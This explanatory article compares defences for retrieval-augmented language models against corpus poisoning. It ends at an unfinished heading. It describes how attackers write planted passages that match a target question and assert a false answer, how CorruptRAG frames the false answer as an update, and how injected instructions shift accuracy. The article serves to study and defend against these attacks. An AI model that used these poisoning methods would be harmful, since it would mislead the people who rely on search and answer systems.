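# Cross-checking sources and suppressing outliers to protect retrieval-augmented language models from poisoned documents

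## How a planted document reaches the model and changes its answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched from a collection when the question is asked, rather than relying on its training alone. Businesses use RAG for customer service and internal search, and Bing and Google use it for the AI answers on their search pages. It gives the model facts newer than its training data and lets users trace an answer back to a source. But anyone who can add a document to the collection gains some influence over the answers. Corpus poisoning means planting documents in the collection so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose.

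Many proposed defences compare the fetched documents with one another. Some select the answer that most documents share, while others treat documents that agree too closely as the likely attack. These two approaches can give opposite results on the same five documents because of how a planted document reaches the model.

### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts: a corpus of documents, a retriever that scores the documents and returns the most relevant ones, and a reader, the language model that writes the answer from what the retriever returned.

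Before any search, software splits long documents into short passages so that the search can return the relevant paragraph instead of a whole article. Korn's *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs under attack, uses a Wikipedia corpus of about 2.68 million passages of roughly 100 words each. Researchers usually call each passage a document.

Most current systems then use dense retrieval, which ranks documents by closeness of meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the text is about. Training adjusts the encoder until questions and the passages that answer them get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into an embedding too and computes a score for every document, usually the dot product of the two lists:

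sim(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q₁ to qₙ are the numbers for the question and d₁ to dₙ are the numbers for the document. The score is high when both lists have large numbers in the same positions. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which divides this score by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their direction counts.

Sparse retrieval, the older method, scores documents by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. BM25 adds points for each question word that a document contains, and a rare word, such as a place name, adds more than a common one. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain many words by chance. If the question only has the word "opened", BM25 will miss a page about a bridge's "inauguration", but a dense retriever will probably find it.

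Whatever the scoring method, the retriever keeps the k highest-scoring documents, commonly five or ten. The system gives the reader those documents and the question, with an instruction to answer from the documents. Nothing in this basic pipeline checks whether a document is true. The score measures how close a document is to the question, so a false document can score as high as a true one.

### What the attacker can do

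The attacker in this literature is limited in most respects. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can publish content that the system indexes but cannot change the user's question, the honest documents, the retriever or the value of k. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), whose setup most later work follows, also assumes that the attacker cannot see the corpus or access the language model, even to send it test questions. It studies two versions of this attacker, one with a copy of the retriever's parameters and one without.

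Planting a document is the easy part of the attack. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page, put up a website, or work for the company whose files the system searches. If the system searches the live web, anyone who can publish a page can plant a document. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

The attacker does have the advantage of knowing which question to corrupt and choosing the false answer in advance. A planted document written for one wording of the question usually still works when users word it differently. When Zou and colleagues had a language model rephrase each question before retrieval, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on their main dataset. Sung and colleagues restricted the attacker's knowledge further. On 162 long scientific queries, an attacker who knew only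 four of a query's significant words, about 40% of them on average, still got a planted document into the top ten results for 89.5% of the queries. An attacker who knew only two words did so for 39.5%.

Few defences try to stop attackers from planting documents. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 works by the point in the pipeline where each mainly acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 cover planting content before retrieval, while four of the 56 papers on defences cover guarding the corpus at that stage. Nearly all the other defences deal with a planted document later, when it may already be a candidate for the model's context.

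### Two conditions

A planted document must meet two conditions to change an answer, both of which Zou and colleagues derive from the attacker's goal. The retrieval condition is that the document ranks among the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that it leads the language model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues test the second condition with the document as the model's only context, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. This test is fairly easy to pass, and a text that passes it can still fail to change the answer when four honest documents are retrieved with it. Much of the later argument about defences concerns this mixed case.

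An earlier attack met only the retrieval condition. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised passages to be close to many questions at once, including questions the attacker had never seen. Against Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Other retrievers were much harder to attack. Against a version of Contriever further trained on web searches, a single passage reached the top 20 for 0.5% of the questions. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack put at least one in the top 20 for at least half of the questions on all five of the main dense retrievers in the study.

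"Success" in those figures means only that a planted passage appeared in the top 20. The tests did not include a model that answered questions from the retrieved passages, and the planted text was unnatural enough for a person to notice. When Zou and colleagues reran the method as a baseline and added such a model, the planted passages filled 99% of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer on only 1% of questions.

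Zhong and colleagues also found that their attack had a 0% success rate against BM25. The attack needed one passage to match a whole group of different questions, and with BM25 the optimisation produced nothing better than one common word repeated fifty times. An attacker who writes for one known question avoids this difficulty and can still succeed against BM25. In one of the two collections that Sung and colleagues tested, five documents written for a single query all reached BM25's top ten every time.

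### PoisonedRAG and its result

PoisonedRAG met both conditions by giving each planted text two parts: one that brings the text close to the target question, and a few sentences, written by a language model, that present the false answer as fact. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two articles; and MS MARCO, built from Bing searches. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five documents.

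When the attacker had no access to the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 was the reader, the system gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Seven other readers, including GPT-4, gave it on 88% to 97% of the Natural Questions targets. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters made little difference. These results date from 2024 and the models are now old, but newer papers still use the planted texts as a standard test. Zou and colleagues formally published the work in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium.

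The paper compares texts containing each part alone with texts containing both. On Natural Questions, texts that only matched the question filled all of the top five places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts that only made the false claim filled 48% of the places and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and produced it for 97% of questions. On HotpotQA, texts with only the false claim filled 99% of the places and produced the false answer for every question. A passage that makes a false statement about a topic is already similar to questions about that topic, so it can sometimes be retrieved without being engineered to match them.

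Korn measured the two conditions separately, using a newer reader (GPT-5-mini) with ten retrieved documents and one planted document per question. A plainly written false passage, with no changes to improve its ranking, reached the top ten for about 61.5% of 921 questions. When it did, the reader gave the false answer 52% of the time. The attack succeeded on 32.8% of all questions, roughly the product of the two rates.

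He then tried a stronger attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one text per question. The planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the update. It was among the top ten retrieved documents almost every time, and the model gave the false answer to 83% of questions. A single document can therefore override the accurate ones retrieved with it by discrediting them, which is a problem for any defence that relies on those accurate documents.

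### A tiny part of the corpus, most of the list

Five planted texts among 2,681,468, or about one in 536,000, can still outrank the clean documents because the retriever picks the highest-scoring documents rather than sampling the corpus. Suppose the best clean documents for a question score between 0.70 and 0.80, and an attacker's three documents score 0.85. Those three take the first three places whether the corpus holds a thousand other documents or ten million, as long as the others score lower. With k at five, three of the five documents passed to the reader are false.

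The attack's success therefore depends on the poison share, which is the fraction of the retrieved documents, not of the whole corpus, that is poisoned. In PoisonedRAG's standard setting, this share was close to 100%. Korn objects that such a test shows whether a reader model follows the only evidence it has, but little about how it weighs conflicting evidence. The objection is fair, but Zou and colleagues also ran mixed cases, in which they fixed how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The table gives the attack's success at each poison share, with PaLM 2 as the reader and an attacker who has no access to the retriever.

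| Planted texts among the five | Poison share | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The surprising result is in the first row, where one planted text among five succeeds about half the time with no defence in place. This may be partly because some of the other four texts, though honest, are on the right subject but never mention the answer, which leaves the planted text as the only one that directly answers the question.

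Newer models are still vulnerable. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports a test with one PoisonedRAG text per question and five retrieved documents. The false answer appeared on 30% to 46% of questions with GPT-5.5 and on 40% to 66% with GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset. Retrieving more documents helps only partly. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents to 50, which reduced the poisoned share to about 10%, the attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

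### What the percentages measure

Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nothing is poisoned. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, since a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Both figures are hard to compare between papers. The undefended system of Zou and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 70% to 83%, and Korn's had 92%, but Korn kept only questions for which a correct document was already in the top ten.

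Attacks are usually scored by string matching, which counts a success whenever the attacker's answer appears in the system's reply. This method overcounts. In the PoisonedRAG study, it counted a reply that named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, because the reply also named the attacker's answer, John Williams, as the composer in an alternate universe. The error in that study was small. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 97% by string matching and 92% by human evaluation.

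String matching can substantially overstate how often a planted document changes the model's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the same replies twice. String matching counted 60 successes. A language model instructed to judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer counted 35 and left nine undecided. The gap matters most for defences that make the answering model discuss the conflict, because string matching counts a reply that names the false answer in order to reject it as a failure of the defence.

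### Five documents about a bridge

To illustrate the disagreement between defences, suppose a user asks what year a harbour bridge opened, and the retriever returns five documents.

| | Documents giving 1932 | Documents giving 1937 | Irrelevant | True year | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3, honest | 1, planted | 1 | 1932 | 20% |
| Case B | 2, honest | 3, planted and differently worded | 0 | 1932 | 60% |
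| Case C | 3, honest but mistaken | 1, an honest correction | 1 | 1937 | 0% |

Counting answers gives the right year in Case A but the wrong year in Cases B and C. In Case C, three documents repeat an old error and the fourth corrects it.

The three planted documents in Case B are worded differently, as they are in real attacks. If they were copies of one text, a system could drop the duplicates. When Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, the attack succeeded just as often, because a language model had written each planted text separately.

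Cases A and C are harder to tell apart. In both, the system sees three documents that support one answer, one that supports another, and one that is irrelevant. The text of the lone document may not help either. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that several attacks frame the planted document as a correction or an update, just as an honest correction would be framed.

Those who trust agreement between documents start from Case A. People who write independently about the same fact tend to agree, and an attacker who holds one place in five cannot outvote them. Others distrust agreement, starting from Case B, and also have measurements to support their view. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings across three attacks and three datasets and found that the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 instances.

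Honest documents can also agree with each other, however, and this can cause false alarms. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across the retrieved documents. Its false alarm rate was 13% on ordinary unpoisoned retrievals and 39% on 17 sets chosen because at least three honest documents supported the correct answer. The second sample is small, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects the recurrence without determining whether the consensus behind it is benign or malicious.

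If three of the five documents give the same year, the year may be right, or one person may have planted all three.

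## The view that agreement among documents shows which can be trusted

When people write separately about the year a bridge opened, those who get it right will all give the same year, while those who get it wrong will mostly give different ones. An attacker who wants the system to give a wrong year, such as 1937, has to compete with all of the accurate pages, and each planted page has to rank high enough in the search results to be retrieved. If that is difficult, most of the retrieved documents will be genuine, and most of the genuine ones will agree. The document that contradicts the rest is then the most likely to be planted, and the system loses little by dropping it.

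This argument fits web search best. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, point out that search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate rankings, so an attacker has to beat those defences before a poisoned page can reach the language model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, think it unlikely that an attacker could take over all the top-ranked websites for a question.

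A vote also forces an attacker to plant more documents. A single planted document can be enough to mislead a system with no defence, but overcoming a vote takes at least as many as there are honest documents giving the right answer. The defender doesn't need a list of known attacks or independent knowledge of the facts.

### Answering from one document at a time

Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea, using a method they call isolate-then-aggregate. The language model answers the question once from each document alone, and an algorithm then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt only the answer written from it.

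For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" give the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues propose two solutions to this problem.

The simpler one extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A word counts once per answer however often it appears there, so one planted document can raise any count by at most one. The reader then answers the question again from the words that reach a threshold, without seeing any documents. The threshold is

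μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten retrieved documents produce an answer, the threshold is two, and a year found in only one of them drops out. If only five do, the threshold is one and every word survives. In Case A of the bridge example, four documents give a year, so both 1932 and 1937 would reach the final step, and the reader would have to choose between them without knowing the counts. The settings suit lists of ten better than lists of five.

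The other method works while the model is writing. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG runs the reader on each document separately, adds up each token's probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. No probability can exceed one, so one planted document can add at most one to any total. As a further safeguard for long answers, when the top two totals are close, the system uses the token the reader would have chosen with no documents.

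### What the certificate guarantees

Because each document has limited influence, it is possible to prove that some attacks must fail. Take the simple vote. If the honest documents give the leading answer a votes and the runner-up b votes, an attacker with k′ documents can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The leading answer therefore wins whenever

a − b > k′

In Case A, the honest documents give three votes to 1932 and none to any other year. The attacker has only one document, so nothing written in it can change the result. In Case B, the honest documents give two votes and the attacker has three, so there is no such guarantee.

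The proof for keywords is similar. Some keywords from the honest answers have counts high enough to pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, and others have counts too low to pass even with the attacker's help. The attacker can control whether the remaining keywords pass. The certification procedure tries every combination of these remaining keywords, has the reader answer from each combination, and certifies the question only if every answer is correct.

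Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, with one planted document among ten. The answer to a certified question stays correct whatever the planted document contains and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. They certified fewer questions that required short written answers, 31% to 38% for RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% for Natural Questions. Each figure comes from 100 questions, with Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B as the language model.

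This is a strong guarantee, but it applies to a test set. The procedure needs the correct answer and the honest documents, so a user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe. The guarantee also depends on the number of planted documents, and the certified share falls to zero when five of the ten documents are planted.

Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 80% of questions against an undefended system, 15% against keyword voting and 11% against the token method. With keyword voting, accuracy was 72% under attack, although Xiang and colleagues could certify only 38%. Without an attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for the undefended system. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer.

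Xiang and colleagues state that *useful* honest documents must outnumber planted ones. An honest page that never mentions the date doesn't count toward that majority, which makes the requirement harder to meet. When Shen and colleagues checked Google results for three question sets, on average only 26%, 31% and 19% of the documents retrieved for a question contained the correct answer word for word. These figures are undercounts, since a page can give the answer in other words, but they amount to two or three documents in a list of ten, and an attacker might plant as many.

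### Why the documents have to be kept apart

Putting all the documents in one prompt and telling the reader to follow the majority would take less computation, but the reader does not process the documents separately. Language models use attention, which makes each token's internal representation depend on the tokens before it. If an honest passage comes after a planted one, its representation depends partly on the planted text.

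Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) measured this effect in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. They compared the model's internal representations of honest documents from two runs, one with an ordinary prompt and one in which the documents could not attend to one another. The model was significantly less likely to answer correctly from the representations formed in the ordinary prompt.

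The order of the documents also matters when they are combined in one prompt, though it would not matter in a vote. Shen and colleagues tested prompt injection, an attack in which the planted document contains instructions to the model. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, one such document cut accuracy from 64% to 49% when it came first of ten and to 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 77% to 49% when the document came first and to 64% when it came last.

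Dekel and colleagues' defence, Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), blocks attention between retrieved documents but lets the question and the answer attend to all of them. It needs no retraining or extra model calls. With one planted document among five and Llama-8B generating the answers, SDAG reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions, from 47% to 20% on TriviaQA and from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA.

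SDAG leaves the language model to weigh conflicting documents as it writes the answer, rather than counting votes. With two planted documents among five, the attack succeeded on 39% of Natural Questions queries, down from 52%, but accuracy fell from 25% to 23%, so some of the queries on which SDAG stopped the attack still got wrong answers. The method also requires control of the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and it lowered accuracy when no documents were poisoned until Dekel and colleagues briefly trained the model further.

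### The largest set of documents without a contradiction

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also starts with isolated answers, but uses them only to choose which documents to trust. It then gives the reader the full text of those documents. The procedure for a list of up to about 20 documents is as follows.

1. The reader answers the question from each document alone. In the experiments, the system discarded any document for which the reader answered "I don't know".
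2. A natural language inference model, a smaller model trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system treats a pair as contradictory if the model puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5.
3. The system builds a contradiction graph, in which each document is a point and a line joins each contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it compares them by search rank, starting from the top, and takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
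5. The reader answers the question from all the documents in that set together.

The fourth step can be very slow on large graphs, but 20 documents have only about a million subsets, and an ordinary processor can check them in milliseconds. The threshold of 0.5 is not critical, since the inference model's probabilities were usually close to zero or one, and Shen and colleagues saw little change when they moved the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

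Testing for contradictions also helps with differences in wording. In slides for the conference, Shen and colleagues use a question about the best-selling phone in the United States. Two documents give "iPhone 14", a third gives "iPhone", and two planted ones give "fakePhone". Counting identical answers would leave "iPhone 14" and "fakePhone" tied at two each. But "iPhone" doesn't contradict "iPhone 14", so the largest consistent set contains all three honest documents.

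In Case A of the bridge example, the irrelevant document drops out at the first step. The document giving 1937 contradicts each of the three giving 1932, so the graph has three lines. The largest set without a line is the three honest documents, and the reader never sees the planted one. (The same steps would remove the honest correction in Case C.)

In Case B, two honest documents each contradict three planted ones, which makes six lines. The planted documents form the largest set that agrees, so the algorithm removes both honest ones. This leaves the reader worse off than with no defence, because the planted share of what it reads rises from 60% to 100%, and the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more often as that share grew.

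If the attacker had planted only two documents in Case B, the sets would tie and the higher-ranked set would win. That helps if the honest pages rank higher, but PoisonedRAG's texts usually ranked at the top in the corpus that Zou and colleagues used.

### The theorem and its conditions

Shen and colleagues prove two results about this algorithm. The simpler one assumes that the inference model never makes a mistake. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the algorithm selects exactly the honest ones. The honest documents all agree, so they form a set without contradictions. Each planted document contradicts every honest one, so any set without contradictions that includes a planted document contains only planted ones and must be smaller. The result relies on every honest document being relevant and consistent with the others.

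Theorem 1 allows for mistakes. Suppose the attacker holds at most one fifth of the k retrieved documents, leaving m honest ones. The inference model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers with probability at most ε₁, and it misses one between an honest answer and a planted answer with probability at most ε₂. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ / m  and  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

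for some small constants μ, between 0 and ½, and δ, between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. When k is large enough, the probability that the selected set contains no planted document is then at least 1 − e^(−O(k)). In other words, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

In the proof, each false contradiction removes at most one document from the largest honest set, so a set of about (1 − μ)m honest documents remains if false contradictions are few. A planted document can join a set of that size only if the inference model fails to detect its contradictions with nearly all of the honest members. If the model misses 20% of contradictions, the chance that it misses all of five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

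That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, as the proof assumes. But an attacker's wording that fools the inference model against one honest answer might well fool it against the others too.

The error limits are also strict. With 20 documents, four of them planted, the theorem can hold only if the model finds false contradictions in at most about 3% of pairs of honest answers. If μ is ¼, that limit is 1.6%, and the model may miss up to about 25% of real contradictions. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated short lists with a higher false contradiction rate of 5% and with 20% or 40% of real contradictions missed, using 5,000 random graphs for each setting. A planted document almost never entered the largest set until the attacker held more than about three of ten places, or seven of 20. Like the theorem, the simulations assumed that errors were independent.

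### How ReliabilityRAG performed

The experiments used ten Google results per question. The table gives scores with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and one planted document containing false facts. Scores for the first two tasks are accuracy in percent, and the biography scores are out of 100. GPT-4o graded all the answers.

| Task | Defence | Nothing planted | Planted document ranked 1st | Planted document ranked 10th |
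|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 58 | 58.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | None | 81 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

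ReliabilityRAG scored highest in every attacked case here and lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly accurate with one false document and no defence, and keyword voting made it slightly less accurate. Defences helped weaker models much more. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and the planted document ranked tenth, accuracy was 17% undefended, 55% with RobustRAG and 70% with ReliabilityRAG. Elsewhere, on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini and the planted document ranked first, ReliabilityRAG scored 60.4%, below the 66.4% scored by AstuteRAG, a method that also draws on the model's own knowledge.

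ReliabilityRAG was more accurate than RobustRAG's keyword voting when attackers planted more documents. Shen and colleagues attacked the four lowest-ranked of ten documents on a version of RealtimeQA from which they had removed irrelevant documents. With Mistral-7B, accuracy was about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG.

Shen and colleagues tested how much the inference model's errors mattered by reversing its verdicts at random. Reversing each verdict with a probability of one half made the contradiction graph random. Yet under prompt injection at rank ten, Mistral-7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60% when the verdicts were intact and 12% with no defence. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method degrades gracefully. The result also suggests that much of the gain in this test came from giving Mistral-7B fewer documents and favouring the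 higher-ranked ones, which would help even if agreement among documents didn't show which could be trusted.

Rank matters even more in the version for longer lists. With 50 documents, the system can't check every subset, so it draws 20 samples of two documents each, choosing higher-ranked documents more often. The reader answers from each sample, and the system builds the contradiction graph from those 20 answers. If planted documents carry 10% of the total weight, about 81% of samples (0.9²) should contain none.

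This defence works well when the planted document ranks low. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a document planted at rank 50 ended up in the final selection for 0.8% of questions, and prompt injection succeeded about 1% of the time. At rank one, those figures rose to 61.4% and about 22%. The defence is therefore weakest against an attacker who can reach the top of the list. Shen and colleagues reply that this is the hardest place to reach in web search. But in their experiments they reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, so rank reflected how well a page fitted the question as well as Google's assessment of the site, and an attacker can write a page to fit a question.

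### Whether voting loses too much in long answers

Voting on a single fact such as a year is easy, but a biography contains dozens of facts, and most of them may appear in only one source. If the final answer can use only words that several documents share, much of the detail is lost. Shen and colleagues make this objection to RobustRAG, and Xiang and colleagues' own results support it. Biographies written by Llama-2-7B scored 71.8 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval and 62.2 with keyword voting.

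ReliabilityRAG avoids this loss by comparing documents only to choose among them. The reader can then use any detail in the chosen documents, including details found in only one. In the table's biography rows, with a false document ranked first, ReliabilityRAG scored 79.3. Keyword voting did more harm than the attack, scoring 60.9 against the undefended system's 75.2.

The comparison is a little unfair to RobustRAG, because Xiang and colleagues designed the token method for long answers and Shen and colleagues tested only keywords. In the original tests with Llama-2-7B, the version of the token method tuned for quality scored 70.6, only 1.2 points below ordinary retrieval, though its certified score was much lower, at about 39. The biography test is also small, with 50 people in each study, and language models did the grading. Still, the gap of 15 to 20 points between ReliabilityRAG and keyword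 voting is too large to be explained by grading noise, so for long answers it is better to filter the documents than to vote on the words.

ReliabilityRAG has difficulty with long answers because it classifies each pair of answers as a whole. Two biographies that differ on one date may count as contradictory even if they agree on everything else. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that when a question has several legitimate answers, the algorithm will keep one view and drop the others.

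### Ranking documents by their resemblance to the rest

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both run the reader once per document or sample. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) avoids these repeated runs by comparing the documents' text directly. Its method assumes that a planted document closely resembles the question but only weakly resembles the honest documents. In the paper's measurements, the average similarity was 0.82 among honest documents and 0.35 between planted and honest ones.

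GRADA retrieves ten documents, ranks them again and passes the top five to the reader. It first gives each pair of documents a weight:

wᵢⱼ = max(sim(dᵢ, dⱼ) − α[sim(dᵢ, q) + sim(dⱼ, q)], 0)

The first term rewards documents that resemble each other, and the second penalises those that closely match the question q. GRADA then scores the documents with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages by their links. The algorithm repeatedly passes each document's score to the others in proportion to the weights, so documents that resemble many well-connected documents score high and isolated ones score low.

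Zheng and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG text per question. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reader, GRADA cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA. It added about 0.05 seconds per question, while RobustRAG's keyword method added more than 11 seconds when they ran it.

Agreement between documents accounts for only part of the improvement. When the defence used BM25 similarity without the penalty, the attack still succeeded on 13.5% of Natural Questions and 45% of HotpotQA questions. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore came from penalising documents that matched the question too well. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy on HotpotQA from 64% to 50%. The two articles needed for a HotpotQA question may have little in common with each other.

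GRADA also needs planted documents to be a minority. Zheng and colleagues note that several PoisonedRAG texts for one question form a cluster of similar documents. They planted only one because they reasoned that a clustering step could merge the rest. Without that step, the three planted documents in Case B would raise one another's scores.

### Consensus as a position in space

Two newer methods look for the centre of the honest majority in a space of numerical representations. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records the internal state of a separate open-source encoder for the question alone, then for the question with each document added. The difference between the two states is the shift caused by that document. The method subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and looks for documents whose remaining shift points away from the majority.

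To find the majority they use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others:

c = argminₓ Σᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖

where zᵢ is the remaining shift for document i. One extreme value can drag an average a long way, but it has much less effect on a median. RAGSentinel scores each document by its angle from this centre and from its nearest neighbours, drops those beyond a cutoff and keeps at most half of the list.

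Quan and colleagues prove that the method keeps only honest documents under three assumptions. Fewer than half of the documents must be planted, the honest shifts must point in roughly the same direction, and every planted shift must be clearly separate from every honest one. The proof relies heavily on the third assumption, which a defender can't check for a live question without knowing which documents are planted. Quan and colleagues do not claim that every false document meets it.

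The defense performed well against a single planted document among ten. With Mistral-7B, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions and from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA, compared with 11% and 30% under RobustRAG. However, keeping only half of the documents can reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 76% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. The attack success rate stayed below 14% with two planted documents, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

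*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of documents. It forms every group of n documents from the K retrieved, represents each group by joining its documents' embeddings, and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. It then takes the group at the centre of that ball and averages its documents' embeddings, giving more weight to documents closer to the question.

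The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted documents, which is stricter than requiring most documents to be clean. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are planted, 28 pairs (62%) are clean. If three are planted, only 21 (47%) are, and the condition fails. With groups of three, the condition fails with only two planted documents. In Case A, six of the ten pairs are free of planted documents, but in Case B only one is.

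Tan and colleagues prove that planted documents can move the selected centre by at most twice the radius of a suitably enlarged ball, or three times the radius in the approximate version they compute. This bound limits movement in the embedding space but, unlike RobustRAG's certificate, does not guarantee a correct answer. They say they need only a majority of clean groups, but later also assume that clean and planted documents are geometrically separate when they argue that the centre lies among the clean ones. Their main result is an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on MS MARCO with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned.

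GRADA, RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG all treat distance from the other documents as a sign of poisoning, but planted documents differ in how far away they are. Dekel and colleagues sorted questions from Natural Questions by how far the planted document was from the honest ones. Against SDAG with Llama-8B, the attack succeeded on 16% of questions when the planted document was close to the honest ones and 8% when it was far away. The planted documents that are easiest to remove as outliers may therefore be the less harmful ones.

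## The view that close agreement is the mark of a coordinated attack

Voting fails in Case B of the bridge example because the three pages planted to give 1937 outnumber the two honest ones. Each planted page must be close to the question, or the retriever will not return it. Each must also support 1937, since a false page giving 1941 would not add a vote for the attacker's answer. Because the planted pages address the same question and make the same claim, they end up close to one another in meaning, even when the attacker words them differently.

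Honest pages are not written to answer one particular question. One may be a history of the harbour, another a biography of the engineer and a third a list of long bridges, and each may mention the bridge's opening year only in passing. On this view, a group of documents unusually close both to the question and to one another is suspicious, while a document that stands apart is probably harmless. Planting more documents helps an attacker win a vote but also makes the group easier to find, and the defender can find it without knowing the right answer.

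### How close planted documents are

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among honest ones. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary searches, because the honest passages in each test list consisted of one that contained the answer and several that were only loosely related to the question.

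Jiao and colleagues compared three attacks on three datasets, with five planted documents per question. Their clustering method put all the retrieved planted documents into a single cluster in 862 of 900 cases. The lowest rate was 82% of questions, for an attack optimised against the retriever on MS MARCO.

Distances between documents show how a search for outliers can miss planted ones. With PoisonedRAG's standard texts on MS MARCO, the average distance was 0.60 between a planted document and an honest one, but 0.68 between two honest ones. The planted documents were nearer the center of the group than its edge. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA they were farther out, so the result depends on the collection.

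In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, written for The Web Conference 2027, Li, Guo and Xu tested three ways to filter out planted passages. Removing isolated passages eliminated all the planted ones in 17% of attacks, removing the passages least relevant to the question did so in 8%, and removing the tightest group of relevant passages did so in 73%.

### Choosing which group to remove

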